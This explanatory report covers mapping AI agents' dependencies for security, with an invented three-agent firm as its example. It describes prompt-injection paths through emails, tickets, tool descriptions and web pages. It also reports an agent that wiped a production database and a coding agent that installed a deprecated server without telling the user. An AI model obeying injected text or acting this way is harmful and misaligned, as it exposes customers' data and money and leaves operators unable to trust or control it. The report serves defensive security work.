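# Mapping what AI agents depend on to decide where security money goes

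## What does an AI agent depend on, and why map it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. An agent might answer customers' emails, write code, or prepare payments. Besides the model, it needs programs that fetch and send information, stores of data, keys and passwords for other systems, and somewhere to run. Outside suppliers often provide several of these. An attacker who takes over any one of them may gain some of the agent's powers.

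A dependency is anything an agent needs to work, or whose compromise would change what the agent does. Dependencies have their own dependencies. If a tool that searches support tickets relies on a code package that a volunteer maintains, the package is a transitive dependency of every agent that calls the tool, even if no one at the firm has heard of it. Dependency mapping means finding an agent's dependencies, recording how they connect, and using the record to decide what to protect first. People usually draw this record, called a dependency map, as a graph with a point for each component and a line for each relation.

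### The agent as a compound system

The term "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). For security work, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) proposes a definition that suits mapping well. It defines an agent as "any compound system with interconnected elements, including one or more foundation language models", whose elements work together towards goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. The paper rejects a definition based on behaviour because a program that learns to play Atari games also plans, acts and remembers but poses quite different risks. Under the paper's definition, an analyst examines the elements and then the connections between them, and can reuse existing security methods for the many elements that are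 ordinary software.

The three authors come from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research institute RAND and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Their organisations convened researchers from industry and universities to turn many scattered warnings about agent security into a list of concrete tasks, and published the result in June 2025. In Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents*, one of the three presents it as a different way to think about agents and says it is not a complete solution. The recommendations have had no formal peer review.

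The workshop's proposals do not include advice that organisations should map their agents' dependencies. The nearest are a standard for an agent bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a system's components) and a common layered map of agent components on which researchers could plot attack paths. That map would be a reference diagram for the whole field, like the layered model that network engineers share, and would not record any particular firm's agents. The workshop did not prioritise its proposals. Its definition is useful, but the case for mapping has to come from other sources.

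Nichols and colleagues also describe a problem that affects every map. An agent's behaviour depends so heavily on its surroundings that it is hard to say where the agent stops and its environment begins, and no analyst can examine the whole environment. They suggest nested boundaries, each enclosing things that deserve a different degree of trust. For example, a customer who writes to a support address is not a component, but her words can change what the agent does. One way to handle this is to put the mailbox on the map with a note that strangers can write to it.

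### The parts

The model reads and produces text, and some of its output is a request to take an action. The surrounding program, or harness, turns the model into an agent by assembling what it reads, carrying out the actions it requests, and keeping track of work that runs over many steps. The text the model reads includes system instructions, in which the developer sets the agent's job, permissions and limits. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a component-by-component guide to agent risks, also counts auxiliary models as components, such as a classifier that screens for unsafe content, because they have weaknesses of their own.

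A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as email, search or a code repository. Agents can reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through MCP. A firm may run one on its own machines or connect to one that a supplier runs. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do.

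A data store is a database, document index, file system or agent memory that an agent reads or writes. Memory differs from the others because the agent itself fills it in one session and reads it in another. An attack can persist in anything an agent stores and later takes as input, and *Agent Security RFI* makes this point about all externally stored context.

A credential is a key, token or password that lets an agent or tool act on another system. Credentials are easy to leave off an inventory because they are not software, but they largely determine how much damage an agent can do. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, came across credentials that did not match during routine work. It then wiped the company's whole production database, including backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government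 help?*, the chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. The article mentions no attacker, but anyone who had taken control of the agent would have had the same permission.

Packages are ready-made pieces of code that developers download instead of writing their own. Harnesses, tools and MCP servers all contain them. A common precaution is pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Pinning does not cover the new packages that some tools and agents load while they run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) identifies this risk. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

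The agent-building platform means the frameworks, coding assistants, gateways, marketplaces and hosting services that people use to build and run agents. A gateway receives an agent's calls and passes them on to a model or a tool.

Controls belong on the list as well. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a method for extracting dependency graphs from agents' source code, treats a rule such as "a person must approve each outgoing email" as a separate component. Such a rule fits the definition of a dependency because switching it off changes what the agent does.

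### An invented firm

The worked example is an invented firm with three agents, and any figures for it are illustrative. Its coding agent reads and changes code through a code-repository server, its support agent answers customers, and its finance agent deals with payments.

| Agent | Tools and data | Route to the model | Building and hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Code-repository server | Shared gateway | Not on the shared platform |
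| Support agent | Ticket search, email, customer database | Shared gateway | Shared platform, which holds its credentials |
| Finance agent | Email, payments ledger | Shared gateway | Shared platform, which holds its credentials |

Two of the agents use email, the same two share a platform, and all three share the gateway.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a customer emails the support agent to ask why a refund has not arrived. The harness combines the email, the system instructions and anything relevant from memory into a single prompt, so outside text reaches the model. If the email also contains a hidden order to forward other customers' details, the model may fail to tell that order from the developer's instructions and may act on it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

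The prompt travels through the gateway to the model, which in this case replies with a request to call ticket search. Whoever controls the gateway may be able to read the prompt and alter the reply. The model picked ticket search from descriptions of the available tools. When a tool comes from a supplier, the supplier usually wrote its description, which gives an outsider another way to influence the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misleading descriptions make tool selection unreliable and that agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

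Next the harness calls ticket search, using a credential that the platform holds. The call runs outside code: the packages inside the tool and, if a supplier wrote the tool, the supplier's code. The search returns old tickets written by customers, which go into the prompt. A hostile instruction left in one of them months ago can therefore reach the model even when today's email is innocent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces most attacks on the tool layer to this return path. The agent treats tool outputs as authoritative when it plans, although they come from the environment, the least trusted source of instructions in the system.

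The model then requests the customer's record, which adds private data to the prompt. It drafts an answer, and the email tool sends it. By this point the agent has read a stranger's text, has access to private data and can send messages externally. Some practitioners call that combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum illustrates it with an email agent that follows a hidden instruction to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If the harness saves a summary of the exchange to memory, the attacker's text may reappear in a later, unrelated session.

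Different attackers can exploit different points along this path. In Chu's scheme, a supply-chain attacker, someone upstream of the firm, can tamper with the model, a package or an MCP server. An outsider without that access can plant text in a ticket or a web page for the agent to read. A hostile tool gives an attacker both routes, since it runs code and returns text to the model.

### Needing a component and being steered by it

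Security specialists separate availability (a system works when people need it) from integrity (nobody has improperly changed what it does) and confidentiality (private information stays private). A component can matter a lot for one of these and hardly at all for another. If the invented firm's gateway fails, all three agents stop, and staff will notice within minutes. But if an attacker quietly changes what passes through it, the agents keep working, and the finance agent may send payments to the wrong bank account.

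The gap is wider for components that an agent seldom uses. For example, someone may have connected an outside translation tool to the support agent and then forgotten about it. Nobody would miss the tool if it disappeared, so an engineer listing what the agent needs to run may reasonably leave it out. But the supplier can still change the tool's description, and when the agent does call the tool, its output goes into the prompt beside customer records. A map that includes only components whose loss would break something will omit such dependencies, which is why the definition above has two halves.

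Chu sorts attacks on agents into seven layers, from the model up to governance, and lists integrity as the main target at every layer. Confidentiality appears at four layers and availability only at tool execution, because attackers seldom set out merely to knock an agent offline. This is one researcher's classification in a preprint, and it covers only attacks, not accidents like the one at PocketOS. Availability still belongs on the map, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attacks that exhaust an agent system's computing capacity. It needs its own entry because a backup gateway protects against an outage but does little against a poisoned ticket.

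### Why defenders map

The simplest inventory of AI is a list of models, and for the invented firm that list could have a single line. Fuller inventories exist, but according to Wang and colleagues, the established kinds mainly cover software packages, models and datasets, and so leave out tools, MCP servers, skills and the relations among them. Their example is a program of about 25 lines in which one agent searches the web and can hand work to a second agent, which sends email through a remotely hosted MCP tool. The two agents share a memory, and both run on GPT-4o. A list of models would show only GPT-4o. It would not show that text from a web page can travel through the handoff or the shared memory to the agent that sends email, or that a rule guards against this by requiring approval for every message.

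Reading the code does not reliably reveal this either, because the framework creates the handoff and the shared memory from settings rather than through ordinary function calls. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists other places where an analyst can miss such relations, including plugins, tool wrappers, and functions that a program registers only while it runs.

Some components are also more dangerous than others, often because of what they connect to. The Frontier Model Forum ties a tool's risk to the data it can access, the state it can modify, and whether it can communicate beyond set boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical firm that gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts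 and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Reach, which security teams often call the blast radius, means the systems and data an attacker could affect after compromising one component. In the invented firm, the inventory lists email the same way for every agent, but the support agent is also connected to customer records and the finance agent to the payments ledger. An attacker who gets the finance agent to read a malicious message may be able to reach money, depending on the agent's credentials. Only the lines on the map show these connections, so any judgement of criticality (how much harm would follow if a component were compromised or failed) has to start from them.

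All this matters more because defenders cannot examine every component closely, while attackers may be getting closer to being able to. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that obscure systems used to have some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and went after valuable targets, whereas automated attack frameworks can search through old interfaces, forgotten subdomains and the history of code repositories. Roth wants firms to justify keeping every dependency, long-lived credential and supplier connection. This is one practitioner's argument, but his test is easy to apply if a firm knows what it has.

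Many firms apparently do not know which AI agents they have. TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in April 2026, in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about. Token Security, a vendor with an interest in the result, commissioned the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Even a much lower figure would mean that many organisations have to start by finding their agents.

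## How do defenders find an agent's dependencies?

Defenders can look for dependencies in six places: source code, configuration files, package manifests, gateway logs, the machines agents run on, and the credentials and permissions agents hold. Some of these show what an agent could use, and others show what it has used. Depending on where they look, defenders need anything from a copy of one repository to administrator rights across the firm.

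### Source code

If a firm writes its own agents, their code specifies the model, the instructions, the tools and often the approval rules. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can extract these from the code alone. AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues released in July 2026, also recovers the relations that agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) create from settings. It does this by modelling how each framework uses those settings.

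AgentFlow's agent dependency graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory, and control policies such as approval rules. Three types of edge connect them:

- Component edges tie an agent to its prompt, model, capabilities and memory, to other agents it works with, and to any policy that governs it. They have no direction.
- Control-flow edges show where execution can go next, from an agent to a tool or to another agent. If a policy guards the step, the edge runs through the policy.
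- Data-flow edges show where information can travel: from a prompt to an agent, into a tool and back, from one agent to another, and in and out of memory.

In the previous section's program, one agent searches the web and can hand work to a second agent that sends email. To build the graph for this program, AgentFlow first finds the commands that define agents, tools and handoffs, and traces each name back to its definition. Tracing "send_email" in an agent's tool list, for example, shows that it refers to a remotely hosted MCP tool. AgentFlow then rewrites what it has found as facts in a uniform format, such as "the research agent may call web search" and "an approval rule guards the email tool".

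Next, AgentFlow draws the edges around each agent separately, so that the email agent's route to the email tool passes through the approval rule. Finally, it connects the agents. The handoff becomes a control-flow edge, and the shared memory becomes a data path because the research agent can write to it and the email agent can read from it. AgentFlow draws every step the program permits, because the code doesn't show which ones the model will take.

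The tool recognises 143 constructs in five Python frameworks: LangChain/LangGraph (which the paper counts as one), CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. The researchers ran it on 5,399 public GitHub projects, 71% of which used LangChain or LangGraph. The median project took 14 seconds to process.

The researchers compared AgentFlow with two open-source tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on a sample of 60 projects. AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agent-Wiz recovered 4 nodes and no edges. Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 of the projects, recovered 2.5 nodes and 2 edges. These counts don't measure accuracy, since a tool that reported nonexistent nodes would also score well, and the paper gives no accuracy rate for the graphs. A longer inventory can also omit how the items are related. In a separate comparison on 100 projects, a tool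 from the company Trusera listed 3,615 items and AgentFlow listed 2,295, but Trusera's tool recorded no relations among its items, while AgentFlow recorded 1,008.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a search for security risks. AgentFlow reports a risk when prompt text can reach an agent that can call a sensitive tool and pass data into that call. It found 4,357 such cases in 238 projects (4.4% of the total). The tools could send information outside in 129 of these projects, access files in 74, query databases in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some projects are counted in more than one group.

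Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. The reports were more accurate for mapping, since the path was right in 98 of them. That count includes 25 of the 27 false alarms, where the path existed but ended at a tool that the researchers did not consider dangerous enough, such as a calculator or a read-only database query. Thirteen of the false alarms involved reading local files, which a firm worried about confidentiality might want to know about anyway.

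The researchers also examined 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found 9 risks that AgentFlow had missed. Causes included tools attached at runtime and developers' own wrappers around commands. Estimating an overall miss rate from this sample would require knowing how many unflagged agents the full collection contains.

AgentFlow flagged about 14% of the OpenAI Agents SDK projects and 3.5% of the LangChain and LangGraph projects, but this gap may reflect the analyser's coverage more than the frameworks themselves. AgentFlow models 48 constructs for the OpenAI SDK and only 27 for the other two combined, and LangGraph's way of attaching tools was one cause of the missed risks.

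AgentFlow does not cover other programming languages, finished products such as Claude Code, or agents that people build with low-code visual tools. If the invented firm bought its coding agent, AgentFlow could not map it.

Static analysis can also start from the dangerous operation. *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, presents AgentSecGraph, a tool that finds operations such as deleting a file or running a command, then works backwards to see whether an agent's input could influence them. In 67 repositories, it found 23,866 such operations and recovered a possible path from an agent's input to 41% of them. The share fell to 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for browser control, so the method was weakest on two of the most distinctive things agents do.

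AgentSecGraph also found no explicit evidence about privileges in that run, and it does not try to infer which identity a deployed agent runs under. Most code does not show these details. The finance agent's code would show a call to the payments ledger, but probably not whether the agent's credential lets it move money or only read balances.

### Configuration files

Many coding assistants keep their list of MCP servers in a settings file, which a scanner can read without the assistant's source code. One such scanner, agent-bom, is available from Python's public package index. It reads the settings of more than twenty assistants and coding environments, along with skills and the instruction files developers leave for their agents. It then links each agent to its servers, tools, packages and credentials.

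A basic scan needs read access to one repository. A fuller scan needs more access because some settings files are in a developer's personal folders and other evidence is in cloud accounts. If an administrator allows it, agent-bom can make a read-only inventory of those accounts.

A settings file shows that someone connected a server, but not that any agent has used it. HOL's *Shadow MCP server discovery and persistent access*, a security vendor's advisory, warns that servers developers add during a project can stay in these files and keep their access long after everyone has forgotten them. For a remote server, the file may give little more than an address, and the supplier can change the code running there. An agent built in a supplier's web console may have no local file at all. An empty scan can therefore mean that the scanner looked in the wrong place, and agent-bom's documentation warns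 that "incomplete evidence is not a clean result".

### Package manifests, and the servers they missed

A package manifest is a file where developers list the packages a program needs. A lock file beside it usually records exact versions, including those of transitive dependencies. Scanners need only the repository to compare these lists with databases of known vulnerabilities. This works well for the packages inside the invented firm's ticket-search tool, but it does not cover skills, which, as Snyk points out, can act as part of the supply chain without looking like traditional dependencies.

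Manifests also miss software that an agent installs for itself. In November 2026 the security company Glow published a study by its research arm, Glow Labs, of transcripts from real sessions with AI coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the researchers found agents installing deprecated MCP servers, which their maintainers have marked as obsolete. In one case a developer wanted to connect to GitHub. GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic whose repository is archived and will get no security updates.

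The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the old package's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for it by name. These percentages do not measure how often agents make this mistake. Help Net Security does not report the number of transcripts, which makes the percentages harder to assess. The pattern appeared in several products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a fault in one product would not explain it.

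The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025 from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one machine can fetch the same package many times, and the count does not separate agents' choices from people's. It does show that usage continued after the maintainers stopped supporting the packages. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. An attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use this flaw to run any command on the developer's machine. The researchers had seen no attacks that used it.

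These servers were missing from project manifests because the agents started them with npx, which downloads and runs a package in one step without adding it to the manifest. Software inventories missed them because they were never registered as installed applications. Vulnerability databases missed the flaws because they had no entries in the standard public catalogue. Asking the agent to check first is not a dependable fix. In one session, an agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The article recommends searching MCP settings files for the old package names, which can find servers that manifest scans miss.

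### Gateway logs

A gateway log can show which agent made a call, which tool or model it called, what data it sent and what came back. It also shows how often and in what order calls were made, which none of the files above do. The software developer Simon Willison lists strong audit logging and control over which services an agent can reach among the main benefits of MCP. Some platforms also make administrators approve servers in advance, which creates an allowlist that doubles as an inventory of approved tools. *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes such an allowlist in Salesforce's agent product.

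To get these logs, a firm has to route its agents' traffic through the gateway and store what passes through. For the support agent, that traffic includes customers' messages and records, so the logs need protection too.

A gateway does not record traffic that bypasses it. Willison notes that a coding agent with a terminal and unrestricted internet access can call outside services directly. What a gateway records also depends on its position. At the invented firm, it sits between the agents and the model, so its log would include the coding agent's request to open a file, which is in the model's reply, and the file's contents, which go into the next prompt. The log would not show which other systems the code-repository server contacted in the process.

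### Endpoints

Monitoring software on endpoints (the laptops, servers and other devices on a firm's network) can list running processes, files and network connections, so it can find an MCP server that appears in no repository. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developer environments had live MCP connections, with 4,524 different server configurations among them. Snyk sells security products for this market, and the machines it scanned may not be typical.

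Collecting the data is easier than recognising an agent's dependency in it. In the sessions that Glow Labs studied, endpoint security software would have recorded Node, a trusted program that runs JavaScript, installing a public package, which developers do all day. Detection improves if the software can tell that an agent asked for the installation. Many harnesses can already run a check before each action, and Glow's researchers say security companies could use this to stop deprecated servers without waiting for anyone else to fix the problem.

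Endpoint monitoring requires privileged software on every machine, and employees may object to how much it records. It also provides little information about agents that run on a supplier's computers. If a supplier hosts the invented firm's shared platform, the support and finance agents may leave few traces on the firm's devices.

### Credentials and permission grants

Defenders can also start from the systems they most want to protect. An analyst at the invented firm could open the payments system, list every key and account it accepts, and find out who or what uses each one. This can uncover an agent that nobody registered. Many such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without receiving the user's password. Each approval creates a grant that an administrator can usually review.

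Keys also turn up in files. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stores keys in plain text instead of using the encrypted storage in modern operating systems. Both scanners and intruders can find these keys easily. Any scanner that reads the files handles live secrets, and agent-bom reduces the danger by recording only the names of credentials.

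This method requires administrator rights in the firm's identity system and in each service that issues its own keys. Even then, a grant doesn't show which of its permissions an agent has used, and it may not show that an agent is involved. According to aicentral, Microsoft's hosting service for MCP servers lets tools reach other systems with the identity of the person using the agent. This prevents the agent from exceeding that person's permissions, but the other system's records may then show only the employee. The method also misses dependencies that need no credential, such as public web pages, which can contain hidden instructions that some agents will follow.

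### Possible and observed dependencies

Defenders can find an agent's possible dependencies, the connections it could make, in source code, configuration files, manifests and permission grants. They can find its observed dependencies, the connections it has made, in gateway logs and endpoint monitoring. Either set can mislead defenders about what the agent depends on.

A list of possible dependencies is usually too long, so *Beyond Predefined Sinks* labels its edges "may". An edge means that an input may influence an operation, not that an attacker can exploit it. The author reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting further checks. The author did not count the other 20 as vulnerabilities because of their protections or conditions of use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they give no general rate, but a team that treated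 every edge as a vulnerability could spend most of its time on paths that are already protected. The list can also miss dependencies, such as tools that a program registers only while running and packages that an agent decides to install.

Logs record only the dependencies an agent used in the period and circumstances they cover. A month of logs can miss a tool that the finance agent uses once a quarter, and it will not include the forgotten translation tool from the previous section. A prompt injection can also push an agent into calls that its normal work never requires, so an attacker may use a path that shows no traffic in the logs.

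Defenders learn more by comparing the tools an agent is allowed to use with the tools it calls in its logs than by relying on either list alone. Suppose the support agent's code and settings allow eight tools, and thirty days of logs show calls to five of those and to one tool that isn't in the code or settings. The three unused tools are candidates for removal, which does little harm if nobody needs them. Defenders need to explain the calls to the unlisted tool the same day they find them. The unused tools should stay on the map until someone removes them from the agent, with a note that the logs show no calls to them.

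The invented firm would need several kinds of evidence to find even a handful of its dependencies:

| Dependency | Where it would show up | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Package inside the ticket-search tool | Manifest or lock file | Gateway log |
| Approval rule for payments | Source code | Manifest |
| Forgotten translation tool | Configuration file | Recent gateway log |
| Deprecated server that the coding agent installed | Developer's machine, including its settings files | Manifest |
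| Finance agent's permission to move money | Payments system's list of grants | Source code |

### How many agents and tools go unrecorded?

All of these methods work best when a defender knows roughly where to look, which is harder for agents that nobody has recorded. The 82% figure in the previous section comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that 41% of respondents had discovered unknown agents more than once in the past year, and that 68% nonetheless reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents. The 82% figure counts a firm with one unknown agent the same as a firm with hundreds, so the survey does not show what fraction of agents go unrecorded.

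A larger dataset comes from Snyk, which sells a platform for discovering and securing AI systems. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on scans of about 1.39 million of its customers' code repositories. It reports that organisations have roughly three times as many AI components as a list of models would show. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that 1,004 of the 3,044 customer accounts contained an agent framework, an MCP server or both.

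These scans are better evidence of what exists in code than a survey is, but they do not support the claim in Snyk's title. Snyk compared all the AI components it detected with the models alone, not with what each security team already had on record. An agent with one model, one framework and one database would produce the same three-to-one ratio even if the security team had all three on record. The scans could also miss agents that leave no trace in a repository or related data.

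Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* reports the most direct estimate, from the vendor Reco, that 80% of AI tools operate without IT oversight. That figure covers all AI tools, not only agents, and Reco also has a commercial interest in the problem. Independent researchers could produce a more reliable number by searching an organisation's endpoints, logs and permission grants for agents and counting those missing from its register.

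In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, the most common place to find unknown agents was internal automation and scripting environments, named by 51% of respondents. A short script that calls a model directly may use none of the frameworks that AgentFlow recognises and may have no MCP settings file, so the key it uses to reach the model could be the easiest part to find.

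## What should the map record, and how is it kept current?

Developers already have a standard way to record what an ordinary program contains, called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies updated the minimum list of what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients, each of which may have ingredients of its own. The SBOM gives each component's name, version, producer, licence and identifiers. The new edition adds a hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. An SBOM also records who made it, when, and with what tool.

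With this information, a firm can quickly check whether it runs a version with a newly discovered flaw. But an SBOM leaves out relationships that matter for agents. In its guidance on bills of materials for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) defines a dependency as one component including another or largely deriving from it. An SBOM for the invented firm's email tool could show that the tool includes an encryption package. It would not show that the support and finance agents may both call the tool, which mailbox keys they use, or that strangers write much of what arrives in the inbox. If someone let the finance agent send attachments, the SBOM would stay the same because no package would change.

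### Fields for agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, has proposed an agent bill of materials, or AgBOM. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* adds agent components to three existing file formats: CycloneDX and SPDX, which list components and their relations, and SWID, which uses tags to identify installed software. The work is at an early stage. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and OWASP marks the other two "help wanted".

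Besides ordinary packages, an AgBOM covers models, tools, memory, knowledge sources, and the MCP servers and other agents that an agent has discovered. It records each tool's description and address, and each memory's type, size and location. OWASP wants the record updated whenever one of these non-package components appears, disappears, or gains or loses capabilities. Two omissions matter for security. An AgBOM has no explicit field for credentials, and the list of events that should trigger an update leaves out changes to ordinary packages.

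An AgBOM stores a tool's description but not what an attacker could do with the tool. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a Semantic MCP-BOM that adds this information. It labels each tool as a source, which brings content in, or a sink, which sends content out or changes something. It also marks high-risk inputs and records the trust boundaries, approval rules, validation and logging around the tool. For example, a schema (the formal description of a tool's inputs) may show that "recipient" accepts any text, but someone has to add that a bad value sends mail to an attacker.

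Hao and Tan tested whether these fields help to catch four developer mistakes: putting policy in a tool's description, leaving high-risk inputs unconstrained, omitting audit logs, and failing to validate inputs on the server. They used a deliberately weak server and a hardened one for each of three workflows. Checks based on the new fields caught all 12 problems but also flagged 9 of the 12 clean cases, a precision of 57%. Flagging every case would have given 50%. Checks that used only a component list or only schemas caught nothing, but the researchers had designed the checks to need the extra fields, which weakens this comparison.

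The researchers also use the fields to calculate a risk score, with weights they set by hand. After they hardened the document-handling server, its score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, yet the share of successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 25% in a test of 36 runs. That is too few runs to establish that hardening made things worse, but the result is a reason to use the fields to describe the tool rather than to measure its safety.

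Nichols and colleagues suggest that designers add a field only if they can say which security goal it serves, such as managing vulnerabilities or checking permissions. Without a test like this, a record can grow until nobody maintains it.

### A record for the email tool

Suppose a supplier wrote the invented firm's email tool and the firm runs it as an MCP server on its own machines. A short record might look like this, with every entry illustrative:

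| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Email server 2.4.1, with supplier's name and file hash | Ordinary SBOM |
| Packages | 41 packages, listed in the attached lock file | Ordinary SBOM |
| Tools offered | Read inbox; send message | AgBOM |
| Description | Full text, with a hash to reveal changes | AgBOM; the hash is an addition |
| High-risk inputs | Recipient, attachment | Semantic MCP-BOM |
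| Role | Source of strangers' text; sink for outgoing data | Semantic MCP-BOM |
| Controls | Support agent may write only to the customer on the ticket; a person approves the finance agent's messages | Semantic MCP-BOM |
| Callers | Support agent and finance agent, both with read and send | Addition |
| Credentials | One mailbox key per agent; the shared platform holds both | Addition |
| Evidence | Installed package list and platform permissions, checked 2 November | Ordinary SBOM, extended |
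| Unknown | Whether the server sends usage data to its supplier | Ordinary SBOM practice |

The credentials row should list each key's name but never the key itself, because storing keys would make the map a target for attackers. The entries for callers, credentials and packages work best as links to other records. An engineer can then start from the shared platform and find both mailbox keys, or start from a faulty package and find both agents.

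The last row follows CISA's guidance to mark missing information as unknown. A blank could mean that the server sends nothing to its supplier or that nobody has checked. Even this small record gives the firm something to act on, since the finance agent may not need to send email.

### Required and advisory guidance

Governments have published a lot of advice on these records but fewer binding rules. CISA says its minimum elements create no new requirements. They apply to all software, including AI, but CISA doesn't cover any extra elements for AI in the document and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

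The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published that guidance in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. It groups the elements of an AI bill of materials into seven clusters: metadata, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The most useful element for an agent is probably the system data flow, which covers how information moves between components, including communication between several agents, and which external services the system uses. However, the element accepts a link, a reference or a description, so a supplier could fill it with a paragraph that no scanner can search. The nine elements for the system as a whole include no field for credentials.

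The G7 elements are not mandatory either. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency that took part, says the document is expected to change as AI develops. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the guidance warns that an SBOM is "not sufficient" on its own and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

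The binding rules come from the European Union. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, so it would probably not cover the invented firm's agents if the firm built them only for its own use, but it might cover the supplier of the email server. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that parallel obligations in the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect, and that following the G7 guidance could help with some of them.

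For most buyers, the purchase contract may matter more than the law. CISA advises organisations to request SBOMs that meet its minimum elements. A firm buying an MCP server could ask for an SBOM and add its own questions about tools, permissions and outside connections.

### Choosing versions that fit together

A bill of materials records one set of components. Before installing anything, a firm also has to choose a set whose versions work together and whose permissions it accepts. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) treats this choice as a logic problem. Its agent dependency graph shows which skills a firm can install together, whereas AgentFlow's graph shows how an agent's parts connect when it runs. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author and also wrote the accompanying tool, SkillFortify.

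The graph has five parts: the skill names, the available versions of each skill, the other skills each version needs, the skills it conflicts with, and the capabilities it requires. A capability pairs a resource, such as files or the network, with an access level of none, read, write or admin. Ordinary package managers handle the first four, and Bhardwaj adds the fifth. A version that requires more than the firm's policy allows cannot be installed.

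Suppose the support agent needs a skill called refund-helper, which needs another called order-lookup. Refund-helper has two versions, R1 and R2, and order-lookup has three, L1, L2 and L3. Each symbol is true if the firm installs that version. In the formulas, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | In this example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The firm wants some version of refund-helper | R1 ∨ R2 |
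| One version per skill | Two versions of a skill can't coexist | ¬R1 ∨ ¬R2, and likewise for each pair of L1, L2 and L3 |
| Dependency | R1 works with any order-lookup; R2 needs L2 or L3 | ¬R1 ∨ L1 ∨ L2 ∨ L3; ¬R2 ∨ L2 ∨ L3 |
| Conflict | R2 does not work alongside L3 | ¬R2 ∨ ¬L3 |
| Capability limit | L2 runs shell commands, which the firm forbids | ¬L2 |

A program called a SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy every formula at once. Here the capability limit rules out L2. R2 would then need L3, but the two conflict, so R2 is ruled out too. That leaves R1 with either L1 or L3. Both options satisfy the rules, and Bhardwaj describes an optional step for choosing between them, which favours the set whose least trusted skill scores highest.

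Bhardwaj proves that the formulas have a solution exactly when an acceptable installation exists. If the solver finds no solution, the firm must change its policy or its requirements, and the solver can identify the rules that clash. The graph is also useful after installation. When someone discovers a flaw in order-lookup, the firm can search backwards along the dependency lines to find refund-helper and anything else that relies on order-lookup.

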